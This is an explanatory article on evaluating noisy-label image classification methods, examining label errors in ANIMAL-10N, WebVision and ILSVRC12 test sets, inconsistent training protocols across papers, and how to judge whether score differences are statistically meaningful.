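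Duplicate photographs could add to the problem. Bing and Google often return the same picture for the same search, and Li and Zhu mention no step for removing copies. If a photograph of a coyote was labelled "wolf" in both the training and test sets, a network could be marked correct for memorising the wrong label. If different students gave the two copies different labels, a network that memorised the training label would be marked wrong on the test copy.

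Very high scores could, in principle, help show how noisy the test labels are. The leaderboard page Wizwand's *ANIMAL* lists a best accuracy of 92.52% on ANIMAL-10N, slightly above the 92% that a perfect classifier should get if 8% of the test labels were wrong. If the classifier's mistakes were unrelated to the students', a true accuracy of 97% would imply that only about 4.8% of the test labels were wrong. But the score is equally consistent with 8% of the labels being wrong if the classifier had learned some of the students' mistakes. The score is also weak evidence because the page does not name the paper it came from, and the page's two other entries for the dataset have best scores of about 89%.

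## What does testing on ILSVRC12 add, and how clean is it?

Because WebVision's validation and training images come from the same searches, researchers also test networks on the ILSVRC12 validation set. It has 50 images for each of the same 1,000 classes, so they can test a network without retraining it.

A different team collected and checked the ILSVRC12 images several years earlier. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), that team gathered the validation images up to three years after the training images, using a procedure meant to be the same. They showed Mechanical Turk workers each image with one proposed label, its WordNet definition and a link to Wikipedia, and asked them only to confirm that the object was there. ILSVRC12 also has a test set of 100,000 images, but its labels are secret, so researchers normally test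 on the validation set.

The ILSVRC12 and WebVision teams both started from WordNet names and used images from Flickr. A name that misled people in one project may well have misled them in the other, so ILSVRC12 is not a fully independent test.

### The 2017 cross-test

Li and colleagues tested the two AlexNets from their main comparison on ILSVRC12's validation set as well. The top-1 accuracies were:

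| Training set | Tested on ILSVRC12 | Tested on WebVision |
|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC12 | 56.79% | 52.58% |
| WebVision | 47.55% | 57.03% |

The AlexNet trained on WebVision beats the one trained on ILSVRC12 by 4.5 points on WebVision's validation images but trails it by 9.2 points on ILSVRC12's. AlexNet is long out of date, so the scores are too, but the reversal shows why a second test set is useful. WebVision's validation set alone would have suggested that the web images produced the better classifier.

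The network trained on WebVision scores 9.5 points lower on the ILSVRC12 test set than on WebVision's, while the one trained on ILSVRC12 loses 4.2 points in the other direction. Li and colleagues suggest that WebVision's noisier labels could explain the larger drop, but the four scores are weak evidence for this. Noisy training labels would enlarge the drop only if they lowered accuracy more on ILSVRC12 than on WebVision. If they lowered it by five points on both test sets, the drop would stay the same.

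WebVision's validation set may also be easier. In that case, when each network is tested on the other dataset, the one trained on WebVision faces a harder test and the one trained on ILSVRC12 an easier one. If both networks gain equally from being tested on their own dataset, the table implies that this advantage is about 6.8 points and that WebVision's validation set is easier by about 2.6 points. The ILSVRC12 network would then be about 2.4 points better overall, with roughly half as many training images. However, the assumption of equal advantages is only for convenience, and the table provides no way to check it.

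### Why the scores can't identify the cause

At least three differences between the datasets could lower the WebVision network's score on ILSVRC12: wrong training labels, different kinds of image and different class proportions.

Wrong training labels may lower the network's accuracy less on WebVision's validation set than on ILSVRC12's. If a search often returned the wrong species and the workers accepted it, the network's repetition of that mistake would be scored as correct on WebVision but might be scored as wrong on ILSVRC12.

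Li and colleagues also describe ILSVRC12's objects as clearly visible against diverse backgrounds, while Google's images have plain backgrounds and Flickr's objects are sometimes small. The same class name can stand for different things. Kisel and colleagues found that every validation image in ILSVRC12's "canoe" class shows a kayak. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to written class names, recognised 48% of them under the name "canoe" and all of them under "kayak". A network trained on search results for canoes could have similar trouble. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, so the score for that class depends mostly on whether the network recognises that building.

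WebVision and ILSVRC12 differ in class proportions only in their training sets, where WebVision's classes are much less equal in size. A network trained on unequal classes tends to predict one of the large ones when an image is unclear. This lowers its accuracy on both test sets, but probably more on ILSVRC12, where the images are less like the training images and more of them are unclear to the network.

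Unfamiliar images, wrong labels and class proportions all lower the WebVision network's accuracy on ILSVRC12, where it trails by 9.2 points. Unfamiliar images could account for seven of those points and the other two causes for the rest, or wrong labels could account for most of the gap. To separate these effects, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, first the training labels and then the class sizes. Because all three causes affect the same score, a method can also gain points on ILSVRC12 by handling unfamiliar images better, without handling wrong labels any better.

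### How many ILSVRC12 labels are wrong?

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) note that researchers who train on WebVision often report ILSVRC12 accuracy as their "clean" result. Estimates of the share of wrong labels in ILSVRC12 range from about 6% to 16%, mainly because the auditors checked different images and used different standards for what counts as a wrong label.

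The 6% comes from Northcutt and colleagues, who used a network to pick 5,440 images to check. These were the images for which the network's probability for the given label fell furthest below its probability for some other class. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether each image showed the given label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. The label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. This produced 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the validation set. In 597 of these, most workers saw both objects, so the original label was incomplete rather than wrong. Excluding them lowers the figure to 4.6%.

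Nobody in that study looked at the other 44,560 images, so the count of errors is a lower bound. The network had learned from ILSVRC12's training labels, so it would tend to agree with any mistake that occurs regularly in both the training and validation sets, and the workers would never have seen those images.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, took candidate labels from six networks. They kept the original label without a new check if the networks all agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged up to eight candidates at a time. A statistical model then combined their answers, giving more weight to reliable raters. The resulting labels, called ReaL, cover 46,837 images, often with more than one label each. The other 3,163 images have no label.

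The original labels score 90.02% on ReaL, which suggests that about 10% are wrong. Counting the 3,163 images without a ReaL label as errors raises this to 15.7%, the figure *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives for ReaL. An AlexNet trained on ILSVRC12 scores 56.36% on the original labels and 62.88% on ReaL. That 6.5-point difference is larger than WebVision's lead in its half of the cross-test.

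ReaL is less useful for animals. Beyer and colleagues counted the original label as a sixth vote on animal images, because ImageNet's animal labels draw indirectly on expert websites. The extra vote made it harder for the raters to overturn a wrong species name. Beyer and colleagues consider ReaL about as good as the original labels for classes that differ only in fine details, and better for the rest.

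The newest full audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026), relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch to produce ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators first studied the images in each class and agreed on a definition. They then drew a box around every object that stood out, with suggestions from AI models on screen. By their count, about 12% of the original labels are wrong. The annotators found one other class instead in 5.5% of the images, several others in 2.8%, and none of the 1,000 classes in 3.8%. A third of all images contain more than one class, so a network can correctly name an object in the image and still be marked wrong.

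ReImageNet also has weaknesses as a test for networks trained on WebVision. Its annotators are not wildlife experts and identified species using online photographs. When a class name did not fit the images, they preferred to revise the name and keep the images. That makes sense for networks trained on ImageNet, but WebVision's training images come from searches for the original names. A kayak labelled "canoe" may count as correct under a revised definition, although the WebVision network learned the class from search results for canoes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that an earlier version of the project covered 625 classes and left out most wild animals because they were too hard to label.

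The audits often disagree about individual images. Guo found that ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is correct for 86% of images. Leaving out images with uncertain annotations, Guo gets a label error rate of 11.1% from ReImageNet. If 15.7% of the labels are wrong according to ReaL and 11.1% according to ReImageNet, and the two disagree on 14%, then only about 6.4% are wrong according to both. At least 6% of the labels therefore seem to be wrong. How much higher the true figure is depends a good deal on what counts as a correct label.

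The errors matter most for very accurate networks. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every apparent mistake that a three-billion-parameter network made on 20,000 validation images. Earlier researchers had listed several acceptable labels for many of these images, and only 676 of the network's answers fell outside the lists. Five reviewers examined those answers and discussed their disagreements. In 298 cases (44%), they decided that the answer was correct, the case was unclear, or the original label was faulty.

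Guo found a similar pattern across 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. All of them got the same 1,892 images wrong, and among those with a clear ReImageNet verdict, 61% had a wrong label. As networks improve, label errors therefore make up a growing share of their remaining measured errors.

### The 50 classes of mini-WebVision

The average for all 1,000 classes is a poor guide to mini-WebVision, which has only 50 classes, all of them fish, birds, amphibians or reptiles. In the standard numbering, they run from the tench to the African crocodile. Its ILSVRC12 test uses only the 2,500 images in these classes.

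The best evidence on these groups comes from twenty experts who worked with Luccioni and Rolnick and examined all 13,450 validation images of wild animals. Most images had two or three reviewers, and a tie counted in favour of the original label. Of the seven animal groups, birds had the lowest error rate and reptiles the highest, so fish and amphibians fall between them. The amphibian error rate must be at least 12%, because one of the eight amphibian classes, the tailed frog, has almost no correct images.

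| Group | Classes among the first 50 | Wrong labels in the whole group | Classes with the most errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 7 | 7% to 27% | |
| Birds | 18 | 7% | goldfinch (90%) |
| Amphibians | 8 | 12% to 27% | tailed frog (96%) |
| Reptiles | 17 | 27% | green lizard (86%), mud turtle (62%) |

If the first 50 classes are typical of their groups, between 15% and 20% of the labels in this test are wrong. This estimate is rough because several of the worst reptile classes are snakes, which the first 50 classes don't include, and because the experts did not review two of the 18 bird classes, the domestic cock and hen. The four classes named in the table alone contain 167 wrong labels, so at least 6.7% of the 2,500 images are mislabeled. The hand check of mini-WebVision's training images found about 30% wrong labels, so the "clean" test could be more than half as noisy as the training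 set.

As with ANIMAL-10N, wrong test labels make the differences between methods look smaller but rarely change their order, provided the label errors are unrelated to a network's mistakes. In these classes, they probably are related. The "goldfinch" class is meant for a species found in Europe, Africa and Asia, but most of its mislabelled images show the American goldfinch, which has no class of its own. Searches for "goldfinch" probably return both birds, so WebVision's training images likely contain the same mixture.

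If a training method correctly treats the American birds as mislabelled and learns only from the others, the network will no longer label American goldfinches "goldfinch". This could lower its accuracy on ILSVRC12 by up to 1.8 percentage points (45 images). A method that learned from both groups would avoid this loss.

### Could the same photograph be in both datasets?

Some ILSVRC12 validation images may also be in WebVision's training set, since both teams searched for the same class names and used some of the same sources. If so, a network could score higher by memorizing labels, even wrong ones, as with duplicates in ANIMAL-10N.

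Li and colleagues describe removing near-copies only of WebVision's own validation and test images. In *Flaws of ImageNet*, Kisel and colleagues searched for duplicates within ImageNet, not between ImageNet and WebVision. Neither account therefore shows how large the overlap is. It would not be hard to measure, because the comparison the WebVision team ran on its own test images would also work on ILSVRC12's.

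Duplicate images can noticeably change measured accuracy, as they do within ImageNet. Kisel and colleagues found exact copies of 797 validation images (1.6%) in ILSVRC12's training set, always under a different label. When they removed these images from the validation set, the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, rose from 85.56% to 86.51%. Copies in WebVision would more likely raise scores, because a photograph that both teams found by searching for the same name would have the same label in both datasets. In the mini-WebVision test, 25 extra correct answers raise accuracy by one percentage point.

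### What ILSVRC12 still catches

Despite these errors, testing on ILSVRC12 can show when a method has mostly learned the peculiarities of WebVision's searches. If a new method gains three points on WebVision's validation set and none on ILSVRC12, the gain probably depends on something specific to the web images. A gain on both sets is much stronger evidence that the method is better, because different people collected the sets years apart and they probably share only some of their mistakes.

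Wrong labels also rarely change the order of networks that differ clearly in accuracy. Northcutt and colleagues found the same ranking of networks before and after correcting the errors they had identified. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (Chou, 2026) trained 522 networks on ImageNet, mainly to compare ways of cropping the training images. Scoring them with ReaL raised accuracy by six to seven points but did not change the conclusions. Very close comparisons did change. At one training length, the best crop setting on the original labels was not the best on ReaL, but the settings differed by only about a tenth of a point.

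This evidence comes from networks trained on ImageNet's own labels, so it may not fully carry over to WebVision. Volkov and colleagues found that their corrections raised the score of EVA-02, a top classifier trained on ImageNet, by only 0.05 points, but raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, by 5.1 points. Networks trained on ImageNet can learn its labelling habits, such as which of several visible objects the label usually names. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a network choosing at random among the correct labels would score about 30% on "desktop computer", because those images usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, yet two of the best networks scored 71%.

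A network trained on WebVision has no such help, so the original labels probably understate its accuracy compared with one trained on ILSVRC12. Two methods trained on the same WebVision images share this disadvantage, so comparing them is safer.

The high error rate in mini-WebVision's test classes is more worrying. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce systematic label errors more often than smaller ones. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. A ranking that is stable over all 1,000 classes could therefore be wrong for mini-WebVision's 50.

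Researchers can check this without retraining their networks by rescoring the existing predictions against better labels. For mini-WebVision, the most useful step would be to leave out the images that Luccioni and Rolnick's experts rejected. At least 2,000 of the 2,500 images would remain if the estimate above is right. But these would include only two images of tailed frogs and five of goldfinches, so a reliable score for those classes would require new photographs.

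## How are methods scored, and when does a higher score mean a better method?

A score on ANIMAL-10N or mini-WebVision depends on the whole training run, including but not limited to the method for handling wrong labels. Researchers also choose a backbone (the neural network architecture), the number of epochs (passes through the training data), whether to alter the images at random during training, and whether to start from random parameters or from parameters learned on other images. If two papers differ in any of these choices, the method with the higher score may not be the better one.

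### The usual protocols

The ANIMAL-10N protocol comes from SELFIE. SELFIE trained VGG-19 (a 2014 network) and a DenseNet for 100 epochs on the 64-by-64 images, without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping or mirroring).

Most later papers keep VGG-19 but change other settings. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also trains for 100 epochs, but its method, Jo-SNC, compares the network's predictions for two altered versions of each image. *HamBR* (2026) stops after 30 epochs. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) last lowers the learning rate at epoch 400, so its runs are at least four times as long as SELFIE's.

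On mini-WebVision, the usual backbones are ResNet-50 and the larger Inception-ResNet-v2. Sun and colleagues train both for 100 epochs, while *Dynamic Loss For Robust Learning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains Inception-ResNet-v2 for 150. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) follows a separate protocol from research on loss functions, with a ResNet-50, 250 epochs and images of 224 by 224 pixels. Its new loss clearly beats an older one trained the same way, which is a fair comparison of the two losses, but these scores aren't comparable with Jo-SNC's.

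Papers also differ in which epoch they score. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) distinguishes three figures. "Best" is the highest test accuracy at any epoch, and "last" is the average over the final few epochs. The third is the test accuracy at the epoch that did best on a validation set with noisy labels. Jiang and colleagues report both best and last accuracy on CIFAR, but only one figure per method on ANIMAL-10N and mini-WebVision. *SSR* (Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, 2022) does the same.

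### Scores since 2018

Some of the ANIMAL-10N scores below come from the papers that introduced the methods, and others come from later papers that list them. Plain training means training with cross-entropy loss and no protection against wrong labels. SSR+ keeps images whose labels agree with those of similar images and relabels images when the network is confident. Dynamic Loss learns during training how much to rely on each label. *SURE* (2024) combines several general training techniques and reports a lead of 9.6 points over plain training and 4.9 over NCT, which implies a score of 89.0%.

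| Method | Year | ANIMAL-10N accuracy | Score listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 2019 | 79.4% | Sun and colleagues |
| SELFIE | 2019 | 81.8% | Sun and colleagues |
| PLC | 2021 | 83.4% | Sun and colleagues |
| NCT | 2021 | 84.1% | Feng and colleagues |
| CMW-Net-SL | 2022 | 84.7% | Sun and colleagues |
| Dynamic Loss | 2022 | 86.5% | Jiang and colleagues |
| SSR+ | 2022 | 88.5% | Feng and colleagues |
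| SURE | 2024 | 89.0% | *SURE* |
| Jo-SNC | 2026 | 86.2% | Sun and colleagues |
| Holistic Reliability Propagation | 2026 | 84.3% | *Holistic Reliability Propagation* |
| HamBR | 2026 | 79.7% | *HamBR* |

The three methods from 2026 all score lower than SSR+ did in 2022, yet each comes first in its own paper's table. None of those tables includes SSR+, Dynamic Loss or SURE. HamBR's score is only 0.3 points above the usual figure for plain training. Wizwand lists an unattributed score of 92.52%, which is higher than any of these.

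Where a method has mini-WebVision scores on two backbones, the table gives the Inception-ResNet-v2 score, except in the row marked ResNet-50. Co-teaching trains two networks that pick training images for each other. DivideMix also trains two networks, and treats images with suspicious labels as unlabelled. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions. BEF is the best loss function in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026).

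| Method | Year | WebVision | ILSVRC12 | Scores listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 2018 | 63.58% | 61.48% | Sun and colleagues |
| DivideMix | 2020 | 77.32% | 75.20% | Sun and colleagues |
| ELR+ | 2020 | 77.78% | 70.29% | Sun and colleagues |
| Dynamic Loss | 2022 | 80.12% | 74.76% | Jiang and colleagues |
| SSR+ | 2022 | 80.92% | 75.76% | Feng and colleagues |
| Dynamic Loss, ResNet-50 starting from CLIP | 2022 | 81.96% | 77.43% | Jiang and colleagues |
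| BEF | 2026 | 72.16% | 68.64% | *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* |
| Jo-SNC | 2026 | 82.60% | 80.08% | Sun and colleagues |

Jo-SNC has the highest scores here on both test sets, and it does about as well with a ResNet-50 (82.32% and 80.16%). It leads SSR+ by 1.7 points on WebVision and 4.3 on ILSVRC12.

Some of the rankings change on the second test set, ILSVRC12. ELR+ beats DivideMix by half a point on WebVision but loses by almost five points on ILSVRC12. Dynamic Loss without CLIP beats DivideMix by 2.8 points on WebVision but is slightly behind on ILSVRC12. The second test set is meant to catch gains like these, which appear only on WebVision.

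The biggest jump in the table is the 13.7 points between Co-teaching and DivideMix, but better handling of wrong labels can't explain all of it. Jiang and colleagues trained Inception-ResNet-v2 with plain cross-entropy and reached 72.48% on WebVision, 8.9 points above Co-teaching's score on the same backbone. Unless Co-teaching substantially lowers accuracy, roughly two-thirds of the jump comes from better training settings. This baseline also scores slightly above BEF's 72.16%, although BEF beat every other loss in its own comparison by a clear margin.

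### One method, three scores

DivideMix's scores on ANIMAL-10N show how much a result can depend on parts of the training run other than the method. Jiang and colleagues report 84.0% for DivideMix, *Holistic Reliability Propagation* reports 81.5%, and *HamBR* reports 71.5%. This 12.5-point spread is larger than the gap between plain training and SURE.

*HamBR* deliberately restricts training to 30 epochs, which may account for much of this, since DivideMix may need more. The limit favours methods that learn quickly, whether or not they cope better with wrong labels. Plain training reaches 79.4% elsewhere, so a score of 71.5% more likely means that the network had not finished learning. *HamBR* instead attributes the older methods' low scores to the difficulty of telling hard images from mislabelled ones.

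The baseline scores in the two 2026 papers are another reason for doubt. Both papers list UNICON at 71.1% and LongReMix at 71.6%, although one describes training for 30 epochs and the other for more than 400. Such different training is unlikely to produce identical scores for both methods, so at least one paper probably did not run them under its own protocol. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* suggests that these methods do badly because their designers tuned them to artificial noise. That may be true, but testing it would require running all the methods in the same way.

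Papers commonly copy scores from earlier papers, and often say so. Sun and colleagues say they took the older ANIMAL-10N results from two earlier papers and the mini-WebVision results from each method's own paper. Copying saves a lot of computing, but it puts scores from different protocols side by side. It can also introduce mistakes. Sun and colleagues list CMW-Net-SL's 78.08% on WebVision as a ResNet-50 result, while Jiang and colleagues list the same figure under Inception-ResNet-v2.

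### Augmentation and other general improvements

The 79.4% score for plain training on ANIMAL-10N appears in the tables of Feng and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues. It seems to come from SELFIE's 2019 experiments, which used no augmentation. When a later method that uses augmentation is compared with this score, it gets credit for the gain from augmentation as well as its own. Mirroring a photograph of a lynx, for example, gives the network a slightly different picture with the same label, which usually helps even when every label is correct. It also makes a wrong label harder to memorise, because the network doesn't always see the same pixels with that label.

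To measure how much of a gain comes from augmentation, researchers would have to retrain the plain network with the new method's augmentation. None of the three papers lists such a baseline for ANIMAL-10N. As a hypothetical example, if augmentation alone raised the plain network's accuracy from 79.4% to 83%, Jo-SNC's lead would shrink from 6.8 points to 3.2.

SURE is the strongest evidence that general improvements matter. Its techniques include mixing pairs of training images, averaging the network's parameters over several epochs, and using a different final layer. None of them is designed to find or correct wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 with its original, almost entirely correct labels, the full method raises accuracy from 75.87% to 80.49%, and parameter averaging alone raises it to 77.65%. On ANIMAL-10N, the same method scores higher than SSR+, which selects and relabels images.

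Part of SURE's 9.6-point gain on ANIMAL-10N may come from resisting wrong labels, since mixing images and averaging parameters both make it harder to memorise individual labels. But SURE also gains 4.6 points on clean data, which suggests that a good part of the ANIMAL-10N gain would remain if every label were correct. A method designed for noisy labels should therefore have to beat a well-trained ordinary network, and 79.4% is too low to represent one.

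### Backbones

Switching between the two usual backbones on mini-WebVision matters less than one might expect. The differences below are the Inception-ResNet-v2 score minus the ResNet-50 score, calculated from the tables of Jiang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues.

| Method | Difference on WebVision | Difference on ILSVRC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | +0.76 | −0.88 |
| DivideMix | +1.00 | +0.78 |
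| Dynamic Loss | +1.56 | +2.68 |
| Jo-SNC | +0.28 | −0.08 |

The rest of the protocol is roughly fixed only in the Jo-SNC row. For Dynamic Loss, Jiang and colleagues took the ResNet-50 training settings from another paper, so the larger differences in that row partly reflect those settings. Even so, a difference of one or two points is as large as the gap between many neighbouring methods.

The range of backbones is wider on ANIMAL-10N. *Jigsaw-ViT* (2022) tests vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. It trains the network on an extra task, putting shuffled patches back in order, and also combines this method with NCT. Comparing its scores with SELFIE's on VGG-19 mixes the effect of the extra task with that of a newer architecture. Comparing the same transformer with and without the extra task shows the effect of the task itself.

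### Pretraining

A network that starts from parameters it learned on other images has an advantage that is easy to mistake for robustness to noise. Jiang and colleagues ran the best controlled test of this on mini-WebVision. They trained a ResNet-50 with plain cross-entropy and with Dynamic Loss, once from an ordinary start and once from CLIP's parameters. The WebVision accuracies were:

| Starting point | Plain training | Dynamic Loss | Gain from Dynamic Loss |
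|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.72% | 78.56% | 6.84 points |
| CLIP | 78.04% | 81.96% | 3.92 points |

Starting from CLIP improved plain training by 6.3 points, almost as much as Dynamic Loss did. Plain training from CLIP also beat DivideMix and ELR+, which both train two networks and have elaborate defences against wrong labels. With the better start, the gain from Dynamic Loss shrank by more than 40%. On ILSVRC12 the gain also fell, from 6.1 to 4.6 points. A method's advantage over plain training therefore can't be assumed to stay the same when the starting point changes.

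One explanation is that a network with good visual features has less to learn from the noisy labels. If its features already separate axolotls from newts, it needs only a few correct labels to name each group, and a mislabelled axolotl is easier to detect. Pretraining then solves part of the same problem as the method.

A pretrained network's advantage can also come from having already seen the test classes. All ten ANIMAL-10N animals are also classes in ILSVRC12, and mini-WebVision's 50 classes come directly from it. A network pretrained on ImageNet's labels has already learned these classes from human-checked images, so if it does well despite noisy training labels, it may only have retained what it learned in pretraining. The overlap is less direct for CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, but a large collection of web images is bound to include many captioned photographs of test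 classes such as wolves and goldfinches.

Some methods use this knowledge openly. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a coyote". *CLIPCleaner* (2024) uses these classifications to decide which training labels to trust, and *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (2024) adapts CLIP to the noisy dataset itself. This is a sensible way to clean a real dataset, since anyone can download CLIP. But a comparison with a method that uses only the noisy images reflects the value of CLIP more than the difference between the two ways of handling noise. Fair baselines would be CLIP on its own and a plain network that starts from CLIP's weights.

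A milder form of pretraining uses only unlabeled images. It adds no human-checked labels, so it is much closer to the original task, but it still raises scores. C2D applies it to DivideMix, and in the ResNet-50 results that Sun and colleagues list, DivideMix's score rises from 76.32% to 79.42% on WebVision and from 74.42% to 78.57% on ILSVRC12. Other methods could also gain these three or four points from the same pretraining.

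Papers do not always make clear whether networks started from pretrained or random parameters, even for the best results. Sun and colleagues state that their networks for several other datasets start from ImageNet parameters. For ANIMAL-10N and mini-WebVision, they name the backbones without mentioning pretraining, but describe the remaining settings as similar to those for one of the pretrained cases. The more natural reading is that these networks started from random parameters. If they were pretrained, Jo-SNC's 80% on ILSVRC12 would be far less impressive, because its networks would already have trained on ILSVRC12's classes.

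### Choosing an epoch

Because memorisation comes late in training, the choice of epoch can greatly change a score. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning*, trained networks with plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise. Test accuracy rose at first and then gradually fell. A researcher who reports the highest point on that curve has used the test labels to decide when to stop. These methods are meant for people who have only noisy data and so could not choose the epoch this way.

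Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has ten times as many images as the smallest. At a nominal noise rate of 50%, four of their results were:

| Method | Best epoch | Last epoch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaMUS | 84.12% | 77.57% | 6.55 points |
| Dynamic Loss | 83.71% | 83.34% | 0.37 points |
| ELR+ | 80.23% | 78.91% | 1.32 points |
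| Plain training | 59.65% | 44.09% | 15.56 points |

FaMUS ranks first when each method is scored at its best epoch, but falls behind both Dynamic Loss and ELR+ when they are scored at the last epoch. Feng and colleagues found an even larger drop on CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, half of it open-set, where the method from *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* fell from 80.5% at its best epoch to 55.2% at the last, while SSR+ had 95.2% at both.

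The effect is probably much smaller on ANIMAL-10N. In the closest setting that Jiang and colleagues tried, a nominal 10% noise, plain training lost only half a point between the best and last epochs. The effect on mini-WebVision is harder to guess, because at 30% noise plain training lost 11 points on the unequal version of CIFAR-10 but less than one on the unequal version of CIFAR-100.

Picking the best epoch raises the score even without memorisation. Suppose a network's true accuracy stays at 80% for the last 20 epochs, while its measured accuracy varies from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If these variations are independent, the highest of the 20 measurements will be about 0.75 points above the true accuracy on average. The overestimate is larger for methods with less stable training or more epochs to choose from.

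### Choosing settings

The same problem arises with a method's settings. Jo-SNC softens the training labels by an amount that Sun and colleagues set to 0.8 for ANIMAL-10N, 0.5 for mini-WebVision and 0.3 for three other web datasets. They describe the values as empirical. Anyone applying Jo-SNC to a new noisy dataset would need a way to find the right value without clean labels, and the benchmark score doesn't show how much worse the method would perform with the wrong one.

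Neither benchmark makes it easy to choose a method's settings without using the images it is scored on. ANIMAL-10N has a training set and a test set but no validation set. On mini-WebVision, researchers report accuracy on the validation set. If they also use that set to choose settings, the reported accuracy no longer measures performance on new images. Similar practices are common on other benchmarks. According to *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), many CIFAR-10 studies tuned their settings on 10,000 clean images, which is the size of the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

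Some methods openly use clean labels. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* uses 1,000 correctly labeled images to learn how much to trust each label, and gives the same images to the competing methods that need them, which makes those comparisons fair. DivideMix needs no clean images, so the new method has extra information when the two are compared. The meaning of "correct" is also unclear for ANIMAL-10N, which has no separately checked labels.

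Holding back part of the noisy training set avoids the problem. On several other noisy datasets, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) chooses the learning rate using a tenth of the training images, with their wrong labels left in. In their tests with synthetic noise, Bondugula and colleagues also hold out a tenth of the noisy training data, and report the test accuracy at the epoch that did best on that tenth. For ANIMAL-10N, this split would leave 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for selection.

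*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* argues theoretically that noisy validation labels are good enough for choosing between networks. Wrong labels lower every network's measured accuracy, but under certain kinds of noise, the network with the highest accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest true accuracy. The argument is weaker for real labelling mistakes, because a noisy validation set gives higher scores to networks that have learned the labellers' regular errors. The cross-validation behind ANIMAL-10N's 8% noise estimate has the same problem.

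The experimental evidence is mostly encouraging. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) compared noisy and clean validation sets for correcting labels on CIFAR-10. The noisy set worked better than the usual 1,000 clean images and about as well as 1,500 to 3,000 clean images. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes a method that needs no validation set because it tracks how the network's predictions on the training images change. The method stopped training close to the best epoch in a range of tests, including some with about 40% human labelling errors.

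However, *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) tested methods that use extra information available only during training, and most of them scored higher when clean validation labels were used to choose both the settings and when to stop training. Clean labels therefore still help, at least when the noise is heavy. A noisy validation set seems good enough for choosing among clearly different settings, but a method tuned on clean labels may score a point or two higher than one that isn't.

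### How precise is a score?

Even with identical protocols, a small difference may be due to which images happen to be in the test set. If a network's true accuracy is a and the test set has n images drawn at random, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy on mini-WebVision's 2,500 test images, the standard error is 0.80 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 78.4% to 81.6%. At 88% on ANIMAL-10N's 5,000 test images, the standard error is 0.46 points and the interval is about 87.1% to 88.9%. These intervals don't account for errors in the test labels, which a larger test set would not remove.

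The ± figures in papers usually measure how much accuracy varies between training runs, not the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Sun and colleagues report Jo-SNC's ANIMAL-10N accuracy as 86.17 ± 0.11 over five training runs, all tested on the same 5,000 photographs. If those photographs are slightly easier than average, all five accuracies will be too high, and averaging them does not correct for this. The uncertainty from the choice of images is about 0.49 points, more than four times the reported 0.11.

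If two networks were tested on separate random sets of 2,500 images, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.13 points, and a lead would have to exceed 2.2 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Most neighbouring rows in the mini-WebVision table differ by less than that. But researchers test all methods on the same images, which allows a more precise comparison.

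A paired test looks only at the images on which exactly one of the two networks is right. A clear photograph of a tench that both networks recognise tells us nothing about which is better, and neither does a hopeless one that both get wrong. An unusually easy test set raises both scores, so most of that luck cancels out of the difference. If the first network alone is right on b images and the second alone on c, then

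$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 95% level. This is a form of McNemar's test.

SSR+ and Dynamic Loss are neighbours in the mini-WebVision table, with 80.92% and 80.12% on WebVision. The difference of 0.8 points is 20 images (2,023 against 2,003 correct). Its significance depends on how often the networks disagree, which the two accuracies don't reveal:

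| Images on which exactly one is right | SSR+ alone right | Dynamic Loss alone right | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (mistakes unrelated) | 402 | 382 | 0.71 |
| 250 | 135 | 115 | 1.26 |
| 104 | 62 | 42 | 1.96 |

The lead is significant only if at most 104 images are classified correctly by exactly one of the two networks. Both networks would then have to misclassify at least 435 of the same images, about nine in ten of their mistakes. Networks from different methods and training runs probably differ more than that, so this lead alone is weak evidence that SSR+ is better.

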